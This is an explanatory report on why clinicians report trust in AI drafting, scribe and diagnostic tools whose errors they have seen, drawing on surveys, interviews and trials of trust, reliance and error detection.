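# Why clinicians report trust in AI tools whose errors they have seen

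## What are trust, reliance and error detection, and how is each measured?

Clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to draft letters and notes, suggest diagnoses and read scans. These tools make mistakes, and many clinicians who have caught one later say they trust the tool. For example, a doctor reviews a discharge letter drafted by an AI tool. The letter gives a drug dose of 50 mg, but the patient's record gives 25 mg, so she corrects the dose and signs the letter. An hour later, she fills in a hospital survey and ticks "agree" for the statement "I trust this tool".

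A clinician who reports trust in an AI tool after seeing an error in a letter it drafted may have good reason to. Perhaps she has signed two hundred of its letters and this was only the second bad one. She may also have missed another error in the same letter, such as an omitted allergy. Her survey answer could be the same in either case, so a survey alone can't distinguish them.

Her letter came from a drafting tool, which uses a language model (software that generates text) to write a first version of a letter, a summary or a reply to a patient. An ambient scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note. Diagnostic advice tools propose a diagnosis or a treatment, and image-reading tools mark a suspected fracture or tumour on a scan. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician using any of these tools as a reviewer who accepts, rejects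 or revises what the software produced.

Research has not covered the four evenly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 were about diagnostic interpretation, which includes most image reading, and only 11 were about administrative and documentation work. In those 11, the clinician or coder checked a draft and signed it off, which Strong and colleagues treat as a different activity from reaching a diagnosis with a machine. A finding about radiologists using fracture-detection software may therefore have little bearing on a family doctor using an AI scribe.

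### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a person's stated belief that they can depend on a tool. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Clinical studies often use this definition.

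Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Respondents rate how much they agree with several statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researchers average the ratings into a score. For example, one statement that dermatologists rated in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) was "I believe in the system."

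Reliance is what a person does with the output, whether they accept, edit, check or reject it. Experimenters can record it directly, most simply by making participants accept or reject each piece of advice. If participants answer both before and after seeing the advice, experimenters can also count how often they change their answers. When the answers are numbers, a finer measure is weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 40%, sees the software's estimate of 80% and moves to 50% has a weight of advice of 10/40, or 0.25. For drafting tools and scribes, experimenters usually record the edits the clinician makes before signing.

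Studies do not always distinguish trust from reliance. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 57 studies measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 used behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the software. Some studies used more than one method. Override rates are worth measuring, but they show reliance, and readers who see them labelled "trust" can easily mistake them for clinicians' opinions.

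Lee and See explain why trust and reliance are separate. In the framework they adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour that also depends on workload, the person's confidence in their own skill, and whether there is time. An operator can trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a clinician with no time to rewrite a note may sign a draft that she does not much trust.

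*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they should. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so they are weak evidence about how doctors behave, but the conclusion about measurement does not depend on who took part.

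### Rating one output and rating the tool

The doctor in the example judged one dose when she corrected the letter, but her tick was a judgement of the tool as a whole. She presumably based it on everything she remembers of the tool, and perhaps on what her colleagues say about it.

Lee and See distinguish between the functional and temporal specificity of trust. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust differs between a system's functions, and low when one attitude covers the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes with the system's performance from moment to moment, and low when it responds only to long-run changes. A doctor with highly specific trust might say that the tool writes a sound history, sometimes gets doses wrong, and does worse when the patient takes ten drugs, but the survey had only one item for her answer.

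The wording of a trust question matters because it can refer to AI in general or to a particular recommendation. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked both kinds of question. Their participants, mostly registered nurses, first rated their trust in AI in general. They then read 21 vignettes (short written patient cases), each with an AI recommendation. For each vignette, they accepted or rejected the recommendation and then answered "How much do you trust the AI-based recommendation?" on a seven-point scale. The choice came first so that participants committed themselves before reflecting on their trust.

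Even this careful design partly mixes trust with intention. The trust score for each vignette was the average of three items: trust, how transparent the recommendation seemed, and how likely the participant was to act on it. In Lee and See's scheme, the last item is an intention. Participants answered the three items similarly, which makes the score consistent, but Choudhury and colleagues warn that it cannot replace the recorded choice to accept or reject.

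### Detecting an error and verifying an output

Error detection means identifying a specific mistake in an output, and a clinician shows it by flagging or correcting the mistake. Verification means checking the output against the source record or other evidence. Either can occur without the other. A doctor might spot a wrong dose without opening the record because she remembers the patient. She might also open the record but miss the wrong dose because she compares only the drug names.

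Reading an output for plausibility does not verify it, because an error can be plausible. A reader who knows the drug will question a dose of 5,000 mg, but 50 mg and 25 mg may both be ordinary doses, and the reader then has to check the record to know which one this patient takes. Many hallucinations (content that a language model states as fact without support in the source or in medical knowledge) also require a check against the record, since a fluently described invented symptom looks like any other symptom. Omissions, meaning relevant information that is missing from the output, are even harder to detect because there is no incorrect text to notice.

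Measuring error detection requires knowing where the errors are. Researchers can have experts review real output afterwards, or they can plant errors in it beforehand. If a note contains four planted errors and the clinician corrects one, her detection rate is 25%. A survey question such as "Have you ever found a mistake in this tool's output?" measures only error exposure, which is whether the clinician recalls encountering at least one error. A "yes" doesn't show how many errors she missed, and a "no" may mean either that the tool rarely makes errors or that she never checks for them.

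Edits are ambiguous for a similar reason. A clinician may leave a draft unchanged because it is correct or because she missed an error, and heavy edits may reflect only her taste in prose. Rejecting advice does not show that she detected an error either, since she may reject a wrong recommendation simply because she dislikes the software. The evidence for verification is usually indirect. Logs can show whether she opened the source record before signing, but not what she read there.

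### Calibrated trust, misuse and automation bias

How much trust a tool deserves depends on what it can do. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capability, overtrust when it exceeds that capability, and distrust when it falls short. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust separates good performance from bad. For example, a clinician might rate their trust in an AI scribe at 4 out of 5 when it makes an error in every second note, and give the same rating after an update cuts that to one note in fifty. Their trust has poor resolution, even if 4 is about right for one of the two versions.

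A questionnaire alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the tool's reliability, because an answer such as "agree" cannot be compared directly with an error rate such as one serious error per fifty notes. Researchers also need to know how reliable the tool is on the task in question and test whether trust or reliance follows that reliability. Only 6 of the 57 trust studies that Strong and colleagues found measured calibration.

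Overtrust and distrust correspond to the behaviours that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse and disuse of automation. They define use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse as over-relying on it, and disuse as rejecting a capability that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In a single case, over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output.

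Automation bias is one explanation of over-reliance, although writers often use the two terms interchangeably. It is the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. According to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it affects experts as well as beginners and produces both commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. An omission error in this sense is a human lapse and is different from an omission in an AI draft. A clinician can also over-rely without automation bias if she weighs the evidence carefully but accepts wrong advice because she lacks the knowledge to see that it is wrong.

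### Two measures of appropriate reliance

How often clinicians agree with the software shows very little about whether they rely on it well, because they may have reached the same answer without it. Two ratios avoid this problem by including only cases in which the clinician's initial judgement, recorded before the advice appears, differs from the advice.

> Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

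> Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps the right judgement ÷ all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An invented example shows what they add. Three doctors each judge whether the same 40 X-rays show a fracture, first alone and then with software that is right on 30. Working alone, each doctor is right on 26. In 10 cases the doctor is wrong and the software is right, and in 6 the reverse is true. In the other 24, the doctor and the software agree from the start (20 correctly, 4 wrongly), and no doctor changes an answer.

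| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C, who accepts all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (10 chances) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Keeps right judgement (6 chances) | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Final answers that match the software | 31 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Final answers that are right | 27 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

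Doctors A and B agree with the software equally often, but A scores barely better than she did alone, while B scores higher than both the software and her own unaided result. Doctor C shows why one ratio is not enough. Her relative AI reliance is perfect, but she also abandons her own correct answer every time the software gives a wrong one.

Raees and Papangelis found the relative AI reliance ratio in 10 of their 22 experiments and the relative self-reliance ratio in 9, and Küper and colleagues used both with dermatologists. The ratios suit diagnostic advice and image reading, but not a scribe or a letter-drafting tool, because the doctor hasn't first written her own version to compare with the draft. Studies of those tools have to use the detection rate for known errors and a count of correct passages that the clinician wrongly changed.

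### Three different gaps between trust and error

People who worry about a gap between clinicians' trust and a tool's errors may have any of three situations in mind.

In one case, clinicians notice errors and keep their trust. The doctor with the wrong dose is an example, provided the dose was the only error. Whether this needs fixing depends on how often the tool errs, how serious the errors are and how reliably she catches them. If the errors are rare and she catches them, her trust may be well calibrated, and a campaign to make her more suspicious would take time and achieve little. If they are frequent, she needs to see the error rate, because she can't work it out from her memory of a few corrections.

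In another case, clinicians miss errors and their trust is high. A survey alone cannot distinguish them from the doctor who noticed. This case is more dangerous because the clinician does not know that anything has gone wrong, so she has no reason to revise her opinion, and asking her to reflect on her trust will not help much. Making verification easier could help, for instance by linking each statement in the draft to the place in the record that supports it.

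Clinicians can also show the reverse gap, trusting wrong advice less but still accepting it. In an experiment that Choudhury and colleagues ran in August and September 2025, participants gave lower trust ratings to incorrect recommendations than to correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The researchers had drafted the recommendations with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Warning clinicians to be sceptical adds little in this case, because they already have some doubt. They need a way to act on it, whether that is time to check the advice, evidence to check it against, or a colleague to ask.

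## Do clinicians who have met errors in an AI tool still say they trust it?

Many clinicians who have seen an AI tool make a serious mistake keep using it, and some say they trust it. It is hard to say how many trust it, because the two largest studies, both surveys, report how many respondents recalled an error and how much respondents trusted AI, but not how much those who recalled an error trusted it. An interview study and a trial do show trust and errors in the same people, but the interviews included 25 physicians and the trial only three.

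### How many recall an error

The more careful of the two surveys, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), took place at a large referral hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. The researchers invited all 315 eligible doctors, nurses and public health specialists whose routine work included writing clinical or public health documents. Of these, 145 replied, and the researchers kept 126 after removing people who were ineligible, left too many questions blank or failed attention checks.

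Of the 126 people, 56 (44.4%) had used a language model for clinical documents at least once a week over the previous three months. Stoiacovici and colleagues call them regular users. About half were residents (doctors in specialist training). Nine in ten used ChatGPT, and some also used Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, mostly to write referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries. These were consumer chatbots, and the researchers did not record the model versions, so the results describe whatever versions people were using in early 2026.

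Of the 56 regular users, 36 (64.3%) said they had found a "clinically relevant error" in AI-generated text. The sample is small, so this figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 51% to 76%). The questionnaire defined such an error as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had gone into the record uncorrected, such as a wrong drug or dose, a fabricated finding, or a missing diagnosis or result. Mistakes of style or formatting did not count, so the share who had met an error of any kind was presumably higher.

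Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, report a higher figure that is much harder to interpret. Of 70 clinicians in an online survey run from September to December 2024, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% considered them capable of harming patients. The tools respondents named most often were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

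Neither percentage can be a share of 70 people. For example, 64 out of 70 is 91.4% and 65 out of 70 is 92.9%, with nothing in between. The number of people answering varied from question to question:

| What respondents rated | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| How often they use AI tools | 40 daily, 9 several times a week, 13 a few times a month, 13 rarely or never | 75 |
| How much they trust the output | 30 high, 25 moderate, 12 low | 67 |
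| How often the output is correct | 21 often, 18 sometimes, 6 rarely | 45 listed, though the paper gives 61 |
| How much impact hallucinations have | 9 none, 22 low, 21 moderate, 5 high, 2 very high | 59 |

The 91.8% is probably 56 out of 61, since Kim and colleagues report 61 respondents where they discuss correctness and hallucinations. However, they also write there that 37 respondents had encountered hallucinations, which would be only 61% of them. The 37 seems to be the mistake, because hallucinations in literature reviews alone were mentioned 38 times.

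The 84.7% matches 50 out of 59, and 50 of the 59 people who rated the impact of hallucinations chose something other than "no impact". If the figure comes from that question, the people counted as believing that hallucinations could harm patients include 22 who rated the impact as low and only seven who rated it high or very high.

Many of the survey's respondents were also not clinicians. Of the 75, 23 were physicians, 29 were medical researchers or scientists, 15 were data scientists or analysts, and most of the rest were biomedical engineers. Much of what they reported came from research. Literature reviews had 38 mentions and data analysis 25, compared with 15 for diagnosis, 13 for treatment recommendations and 4 for summaries of patient records. The survey is decent evidence that people in medicine and medical research who used language models in late 2024 often ran into hallucinations.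 It is weak evidence about doctors who review AI drafts before signing them, and the Romanian figure is a better guide to that group.

### How much they trust the tools

Regular users in the Romanian study reported slightly less than neutral trust in their AI tools, although its title, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, suggests that they trusted them a good deal. Stoiacovici and colleagues averaged five trust items and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100. Regular users had a mean of 44.4, or about 2.8 on the original five-point scale, where the midpoint is 3. The average regular user therefore leaned a little towards disagreeing with statements such as "The clinical text produced by generative AI tools is factually accurate." The standard deviation was 12.4, so if the scores were roughly normally distributed, about a third of regular users were on the trusting side of the midpoint.

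People who didn't use the tools regularly trusted them less, with a mean of 31.6. But similar shares of both groups were concerned about factual errors or hallucinations (73.2% of regular users and 77.1% of the others). They differed much more on confidentiality, which concerned 30.4% of regular users and 65.7% of the others. So the people who used chatbots every week do not seem to have been naive about their accuracy.

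Higher trust was still associated with regular use. Each extra 10 points of trust was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of being a regular user, after the researchers adjusted for age, profession, training and other attitudes. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because many of the other respondents had seldom or never used the tools for documents. Their answers reflect what they expected of the tools, while regular users could judge the drafts they had seen.

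The trust items covered generative AI tools in general so that everybody could answer them. This is a serious weakness for studying trust after errors. If ChatGPT translates documents well for a resident but once invented a test result in a discharge summary, her answer may have little to do with that error.

Stoiacovici and colleagues also don't report trust separately for the 36 regular users who had found a clinically relevant error and the 20 who had not. The overall mean of about 44 therefore doesn't show whether finding an error goes with lower trust. Both groups could have averaged 44, or the 36 could have averaged 40 and the other 20 averaged 52.

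All 36 said they still used a chatbot to draft clinical documents at least weekly, although they had seen one produce an error that could have affected a patient. The survey therefore provides stronger evidence about reliance than about trust.

The people in the survey by Kim and colleagues expressed more trust. Of the 67 who answered, 30 rated their trust as high and 25 as moderate. Here too, nobody has published the trust ratings of those who had met hallucinations, but we can calculate a minimum. If 56 of the 75 participants had met hallucinations, only 19 had not or did not answer, so at least 11 of the 30 people with high trust must have met one. The true number is probably well above 11, since hallucinations were so common. But the paper also gives the number who had met hallucinations as 37, and if that figure is right, the minimum is zero.

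### Trust and errors in the same person

Interviews can show the connection that the surveys leave out, because a physician can describe an error and her trust in the tool in the same answer. Between May and September 2025, Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 senior physicians for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*. All worked at a Californian university health system that offered its physicians Abridge, a commercial ambient scribe. Nine used it for more than ten notes a week, nine used it less, and seven had never used it. The researchers deliberately recruited physicians with different levels of use, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of physicians hold a given view.

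Most interviewees described some version of "trust but verify". They thought that the scribe captured consultations thoroughly and accurately, and that it was their job to find and correct its errors. One physician put their trust at 65 to 70 percent and described hallucinations in the same answer. When reading notes carefully, this physician sometimes found that the scribe had filled in a blank with something nobody had said in the consultation.

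This is about the clearest case in the four studies of a clinician who notices errors and keeps trusting the tool. Continuing to trust it is not obviously a mistake, because the physician knows that the scribe invents things, trusts it only partly and reads the notes with that in mind. But an interview can't show whether trust of 65 to 70 percent matches the scribe's reliability.

Another physician described their trust as high, and "if I'm being honest, maybe too high". The physician always looked at the assessment and plan, which records the diagnosis and next steps, and tried to read the history as well. Ketchersid and colleagues report that others admitted trusting the scribe more than they probably should. A questionnaire would usually miss these doubts. A physician who thinks her trust is about right and one who suspects it is excessive can both tick "agree" next to "I trust this tool",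 even though the second physician's doubt suggests that something might be wrong.

In a few interviews, physicians trusted the scribe without seeming to notice it. One presumed that it understood Pashto. Ketchersid and colleagues explain that this physician assumed the notes were accurate for consultations in other languages, including ones the physician did not speak. A physician who does not speak the patient's language might notice a bizarre statement in the English note. But if the patient said that the pain began three weeks ago and the note says three days, the physician could not detect the error from the recording or from memory of the patient's words. Any errors this physician had caught in notes from English consultations would not show how accurate the scribe was in Pashto.

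The trial connects errors and trust in a different way, because the researchers know roughly how good the drafts were. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025) studied reports on nerve and muscle tests, which measure electrical activity to diagnose problems such as a trapped nerve. In January and February 2025, they randomly assigned 200 patients at a hospital in Haifa either to have a physician write the report as usual or to have an AI system draft it and a physician revise the draft. The system consisted of several copies of a GPT-4o-class language model, each with its own task, which exchanged messages until they agreed on a draft.

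The drafts needed a lot of correction. Specialists who did not know how each report was produced scored its findings and diagnosis from 0 to 1. The AI drafts averaged 0.70. After physicians revised them, they averaged 0.94, the same as reports physicians wrote without AI. In 7 of 100 patients, the AI had confused a normal test with an abnormal one. The physicians also cut the drafts from an average of 205 words to 93 and removed most of the recommendations. Some of these changes were stylistic, but the higher scores show that the physicians also corrected substance.

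At the end of the trial, the physicians rated their trust in the AI's findings and diagnostic suggestions at an average of 3.7 out of 5, but rated its ease of use at 1.7. Gorenshtein and colleagues also found that satisfaction with the AI was not linked to how much revision was needed. At first sight, these physicians fit the pattern this report examines, since they corrected poor drafts for a month and still said they trusted the tool.

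However, only three physicians took part. If they answered in whole numbers, an average of 3.7 with the reported standard deviation of 0.6 means two chose 4 and one chose 3. If one physician had answered a point higher or lower, the average would have moved by a third of a point.

The evidence that satisfaction was unrelated to revision is weaker still. According to the methods, the researchers compared each physician's answers in the final survey with the average revision of the reports that physician had worked on, which gives only three data points. Three people can be ranked in only six orders, so the rankings for satisfaction and revision would match perfectly, in the same or opposite direction, one time in three by chance. No rank correlation between three people can therefore reach the usual 5% threshold for significance, so the trial's failure to find a link is not evidence about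 whether one exists.

The paper gives no trust rating from before the trial, so a 3.7 could be a fall from 5 or a rise from 2. Gorenshtein and colleagues asked about trust after each report, which could have shown whether it fell after a bad draft. But they combined that answer with ratings of revision effort, wording and usability into a single score. A draft that needed heavy rewriting would lower that score even if the physician's trust had not changed.

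The trial also shows how loosely people describe trust scores. In the abstract, 3.7 is "moderate trust", while in the results section it is above moderate. The conclusion then cites surveys by other researchers and names low trust in AI outputs as a consistent barrier, although the three physicians in this trial gave trust one of their higher ratings.

### Do people who have met errors check more?

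Clinicians' continued use of a tool is less worrying if they respond to its errors by checking more carefully. Stoiacovici and colleagues asked regular users what percentage of the AI-generated text that went into the record they had first checked line by line against the source information. The mean answer was 70.3%.

Taken at face value, that leaves about 30% of the text without a line-by-line check. Respondents may still have skimmed that text or edited it from memory. They may also have concentrated on the passages where they expected errors, such as drug doses, and the survey can't distinguish that sensible strategy from carelessness. But respondents were estimating their own diligence, so they probably overstated how much they checked.

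Users who had found a clinically relevant error reported checking 74.1% of the text, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. The difference of 10.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 20.5, so the true difference could be negligible or quite large.

Finding an error may have taught these people to check, but checking is also how people find errors. Suppose two residents use the same chatbot for the same number of letters, and one checks nine letters in ten while the other checks half. The first is more likely to have found an error, even if neither has ever changed her habits. The survey questioned everyone once, so it can't separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to follow people over time and see whether they checked more after finding an error.

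Among regular users, higher trust in AI also tended to go with less checking. The rank correlation was modest, at −0.31 (confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06), where −1 would mean that people who trusted AI more always checked less.

Part of this relationship is built into the questionnaire, because two of the five trust items are about checking. One is whether the respondent would trust an AI-drafted discharge summary after a brief read-through. The other is whether AI output needs checking word by word, and agreement lowers the trust score. Someone who believes in checking everything will score low on these items and will also report checking a lot. A correlation using only the three items about accuracy would be a fairer test, but Stoiacovici and colleagues do not report one. They describe the analysis as exploratory and point out that more trust could lead to less checking, or less checking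 to more trust.

In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 51 people (85% of those who answered) said they cross-referenced the output with external sources when they met hallucinations, and 12 said they consulted colleagues or experts. This is only partly reassuring, because such checks cover only the errors they already suspected.

### People who stopped using the tool

The researchers analysed the error question only for regular users, which partly explains the finding that the Romanian users kept using chatbots after an error. A nurse who tried ChatGPT, found a wrong dose and gave up would have counted as a non-user and been left out of the 64.3%.

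The people most likely to have cut back are the 23 occasional users, who had used a chatbot for documents in the previous three months but less than weekly. Stoiacovici and colleagues asked them the error question too but did not analyse their answers. If all 23 had found a clinically relevant error, 36 of the 59 people who had found one (61%) would still be using chatbots weekly. The paper classes another 47 people as never having used AI for documents, but the questionnaire covered only the past three months, so some of them may have tried it earlier and stopped.

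Some people in the other studies did stop trusting or using the AI. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 11 people said they had stopped using it in response to hallucinations, though the paper doesn't make clear whether they stopped altogether or only for that task. One physician interviewed by Ketchersid and colleagues found that the AI scribe made mistakes and didn't work very well, and became very pessimistic about relying on it for a legal medical record. The experience also made this physician doubt referral notes from colleagues who used AI.

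Clinicians can stop using a tool for reasons other than lost trust. Another interviewee gave the scribe back because it organised notes badly and slowed the work down. Trust can also grow with use. One physician began with low trust in the scribe and came to trust it more after seeing that it could record the context of a patient's problem. Studies that include only current users will contain many people like this physician and few who were disappointed with the tool.

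### Errors that nobody recalls

Clinicians can recall only the errors that somebody caught, so their answer to a yes-or-no question about whether they have seen errors depends both on how often the tool is wrong and on how often they notice.

Survey answers about whether clinicians have found errors and whether they trust a tool may not show how many errors they miss. In an invented example, two doctors each sign 120 AI-drafted letters. Doctor D's tool makes a serious error in 1 letter in 100, and she catches every one. Doctor E's tool makes a serious error in 2 letters in 100, and she catches half of them. Each doctor has about a 70% chance of catching at least one error, so they are equally likely to report having found one, and they may well report the same trust. But Doctor D has signed no letters with serious errors, while Doctor E has signed just over one on average.

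A doctor who never checks the tool's output would look better in a survey than either of them, because she would have no serious error to report. Some of the 20 regular users in Romania who recalled no clinically relevant error may not have checked, while others may have been lucky or used the tools less.

The word "ever" also makes the answers hard to interpret, because it sets no time limit. A resident who found a fabrication in ChatGPT's output in 2023 and one who found one the week before the survey both count as having found an error. By early 2026, the model the first resident used may have been retired long before, so she could trust the current one without ignoring the error she saw.

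In the interviews by Ketchersid and colleagues, the only reports of missed errors came from several physicians who had noticed inaccuracies in notes their colleagues had signed. In one case, a primary care physician's note included recommendations that would normally come from a surgical specialist, which suggested that AI had written them and nobody had edited them properly. This evidence is second-hand, and the physician who read the note may have been wrong about where the text came from. But if AI did write it, the physician who signed the note would probably have had no error to report in a survey.

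One interviewee worried about visits where a medical student sees the patient. If the scribe gets something wrong and the student misses it, the supervising physician, who never asked the patient that question, signs the note with no way to recognise the mistake.

Gorenshtein and colleagues came closest to measuring what physicians missed, because they had independent specialists score the finished reports. However, the specialists scored each report as a whole, and the published results do not show which of the AI's errors remained after the physicians' revisions. Some may have remained, since the average score was 0.94, but physicians working without AI reached the same score, so the shortfall could equally be due to the physicians' own mistakes.

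## Do clinicians mark AI-written documents down for the errors in them?

Clinicians mark AI-written documents down only slightly for errors, and most clearly when they are asked to check the document against the patient's record. This small markdown may not show in an overall quality score, so a set of AI-written letters can score about the same as a physician-written set despite having more errors.

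### What goes wrong in an AI-written note

The most detailed count of errors comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4-32k-0613, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, write notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them role-played primary care visits. They then asked 50 doctors to review the notes sentence by sentence. Two doctors marked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

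The doctors checked each sentence of the note for hallucinations and each sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant information that the note omitted. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and "minor" otherwise.

Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those (44%) were major. Asgari and colleagues sorted them into four kinds, shown here with invented examples:

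| Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | The note records a chest examination that nobody did |
| Negation | 56 | The patient reports a penicillin allergy, and the note says "no allergies" |
| Contextual, mixing unrelated topics | 33 | The mother's diabetes appears among the patient's own conditions |
| Causality | 20 | The note blames a new tablet for the patient's tiredness, though the doctor never linked them |

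None of these examples would look odd to someone reading only the note. Asgari and colleagues were most worried about negations, which mostly appeared in the plan, where other clinicians look for instructions.

Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major. A single hallucination was more likely than a single omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors. A doctor who checks a draft only for invented statements is therefore looking for the smaller share of the major errors.

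The percentages look reassuring partly because they are calculated per sentence, while a doctor signs whole notes. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences each. The 84 major hallucinations could have affected up to 84 notes, or 19%, and there were about two major omissions for every three notes. The 3.45% omission rate is also a share of everything said in the consultation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

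These rates are out of date because they describe a 2023 model. They also don't describe any single tool, because Asgari and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, most of which tested different instructions and workflows on 25 notes each. In one experiment, the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, and the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. In another, with more refined instructions, the same model made 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. One of the 18 experiments used notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions.

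All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first instructions they tested came from the company's own product, so they had a commercial interest in showing that refining the instructions works. Their claim to have eliminated major omissions rests on a small sample of 25 notes. The classification of errors is still useful, and so is the finding that the same model can be safe or unsafe depending on how a company sets it up.

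### When reviewers see only the letter

The doctors in that study were paid to look for errors. Reviewers in a Dutch hospital had a task closer to that of a family doctor receiving a discharge letter. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) took 292 letters that physicians at the University Medical Centre Groningen wrote in one week of April 2025. They also had GPT-4o write a summary for each patient, using a tool built into the hospital's record system by its supplier, Epic. Nobody edited the AI's text.

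Eight clinicians reviewed the summaries, two for each pair. They did not know which summary came from the AI, and the order was random. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5, then answered yes or no to "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?" They had no checklist for the trust question because Mehri and colleagues wanted them to judge as they would in ordinary work.

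| | AI summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Both reviewers trusted it | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One reviewer trusted it | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Neither reviewer trusted it | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

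Neither the total scores nor the correctness scores (p = 0.14) differed significantly between the AI and physician summaries, but reviewers more often said they would not trust the AI summaries. They said so in 52 of 584 individual answers about AI summaries, compared with 13 of 584 about physician summaries.

Even if the reviewers were a little prejudiced, the correctness scores can't show that the AI summaries were as accurate as the physicians', because the reviewers did not have the full patient record. They might notice that the two summaries in a pair disagreed, but they couldn't tell which one was right. For the same reason, it means little that no reviewer reported a hallucination. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors often read discharge letters without the hospital record too, so the study realistically tests whether a letter convinces its reader, though it is a weak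 test of the letter's accuracy.

The scores also had little room to differ. Most were close to the maximum, which Mehri and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden small differences.

Some of the lower trust in the AI summaries may reflect real faults. Twenty of the summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, which is the main thing a discharge summary is meant to record, and nine lacked the management plan. But the paper doesn't show whether these 20 are among the 43 that at least one reviewer declined to trust.

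Style is another possible reason. In earlier work by the same group, clinicians could usually tell which summaries an AI had written, so some of the reviewers in Groningen may have guessed too, and marked a letter down because of who they thought wrote it. If so, the gap in trust would have little to do with errors. (In that earlier work, clinicians trusted the two kinds of summary about equally, so recognising an AI's style does not always put them off.)

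The reviewers had also never used the tool, so their answers show trust in single letters and not in the tool as a whole.

### When reviewers check the record

Testing whether documents with more errors get lower ratings requires error counts and ratings for the same documents. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) reports both. The researchers randomly chose 100 hospital stays of three to six days from the records of the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of each discharge summary from the clinical notes. Twenty-two physicians then compared these with the original physician-written summaries, without knowing which was which.

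Fourteen of the 22 physicians were hospitalists, who look after patients in hospital. They checked both summaries against all the notes from the stay, listed every error and rated its potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The other eight represented the people who receive such summaries. Three were primary care physicians and five worked in nursing facilities. They rated quality but did not check for errors.

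The AI summaries had 60% more errors than the physicians' summaries, an average of 2.91 each against 1.82. Most of the difference came from omissions (1.75 against 0.86), but the AI summaries also had more inaccuracies (0.93 against 0.65). Hallucinations were about equally rare in both (0.23 against 0.31). Some of the physicians' apparent hallucinations may have been true, since a physician can know things that aren't in the notes.

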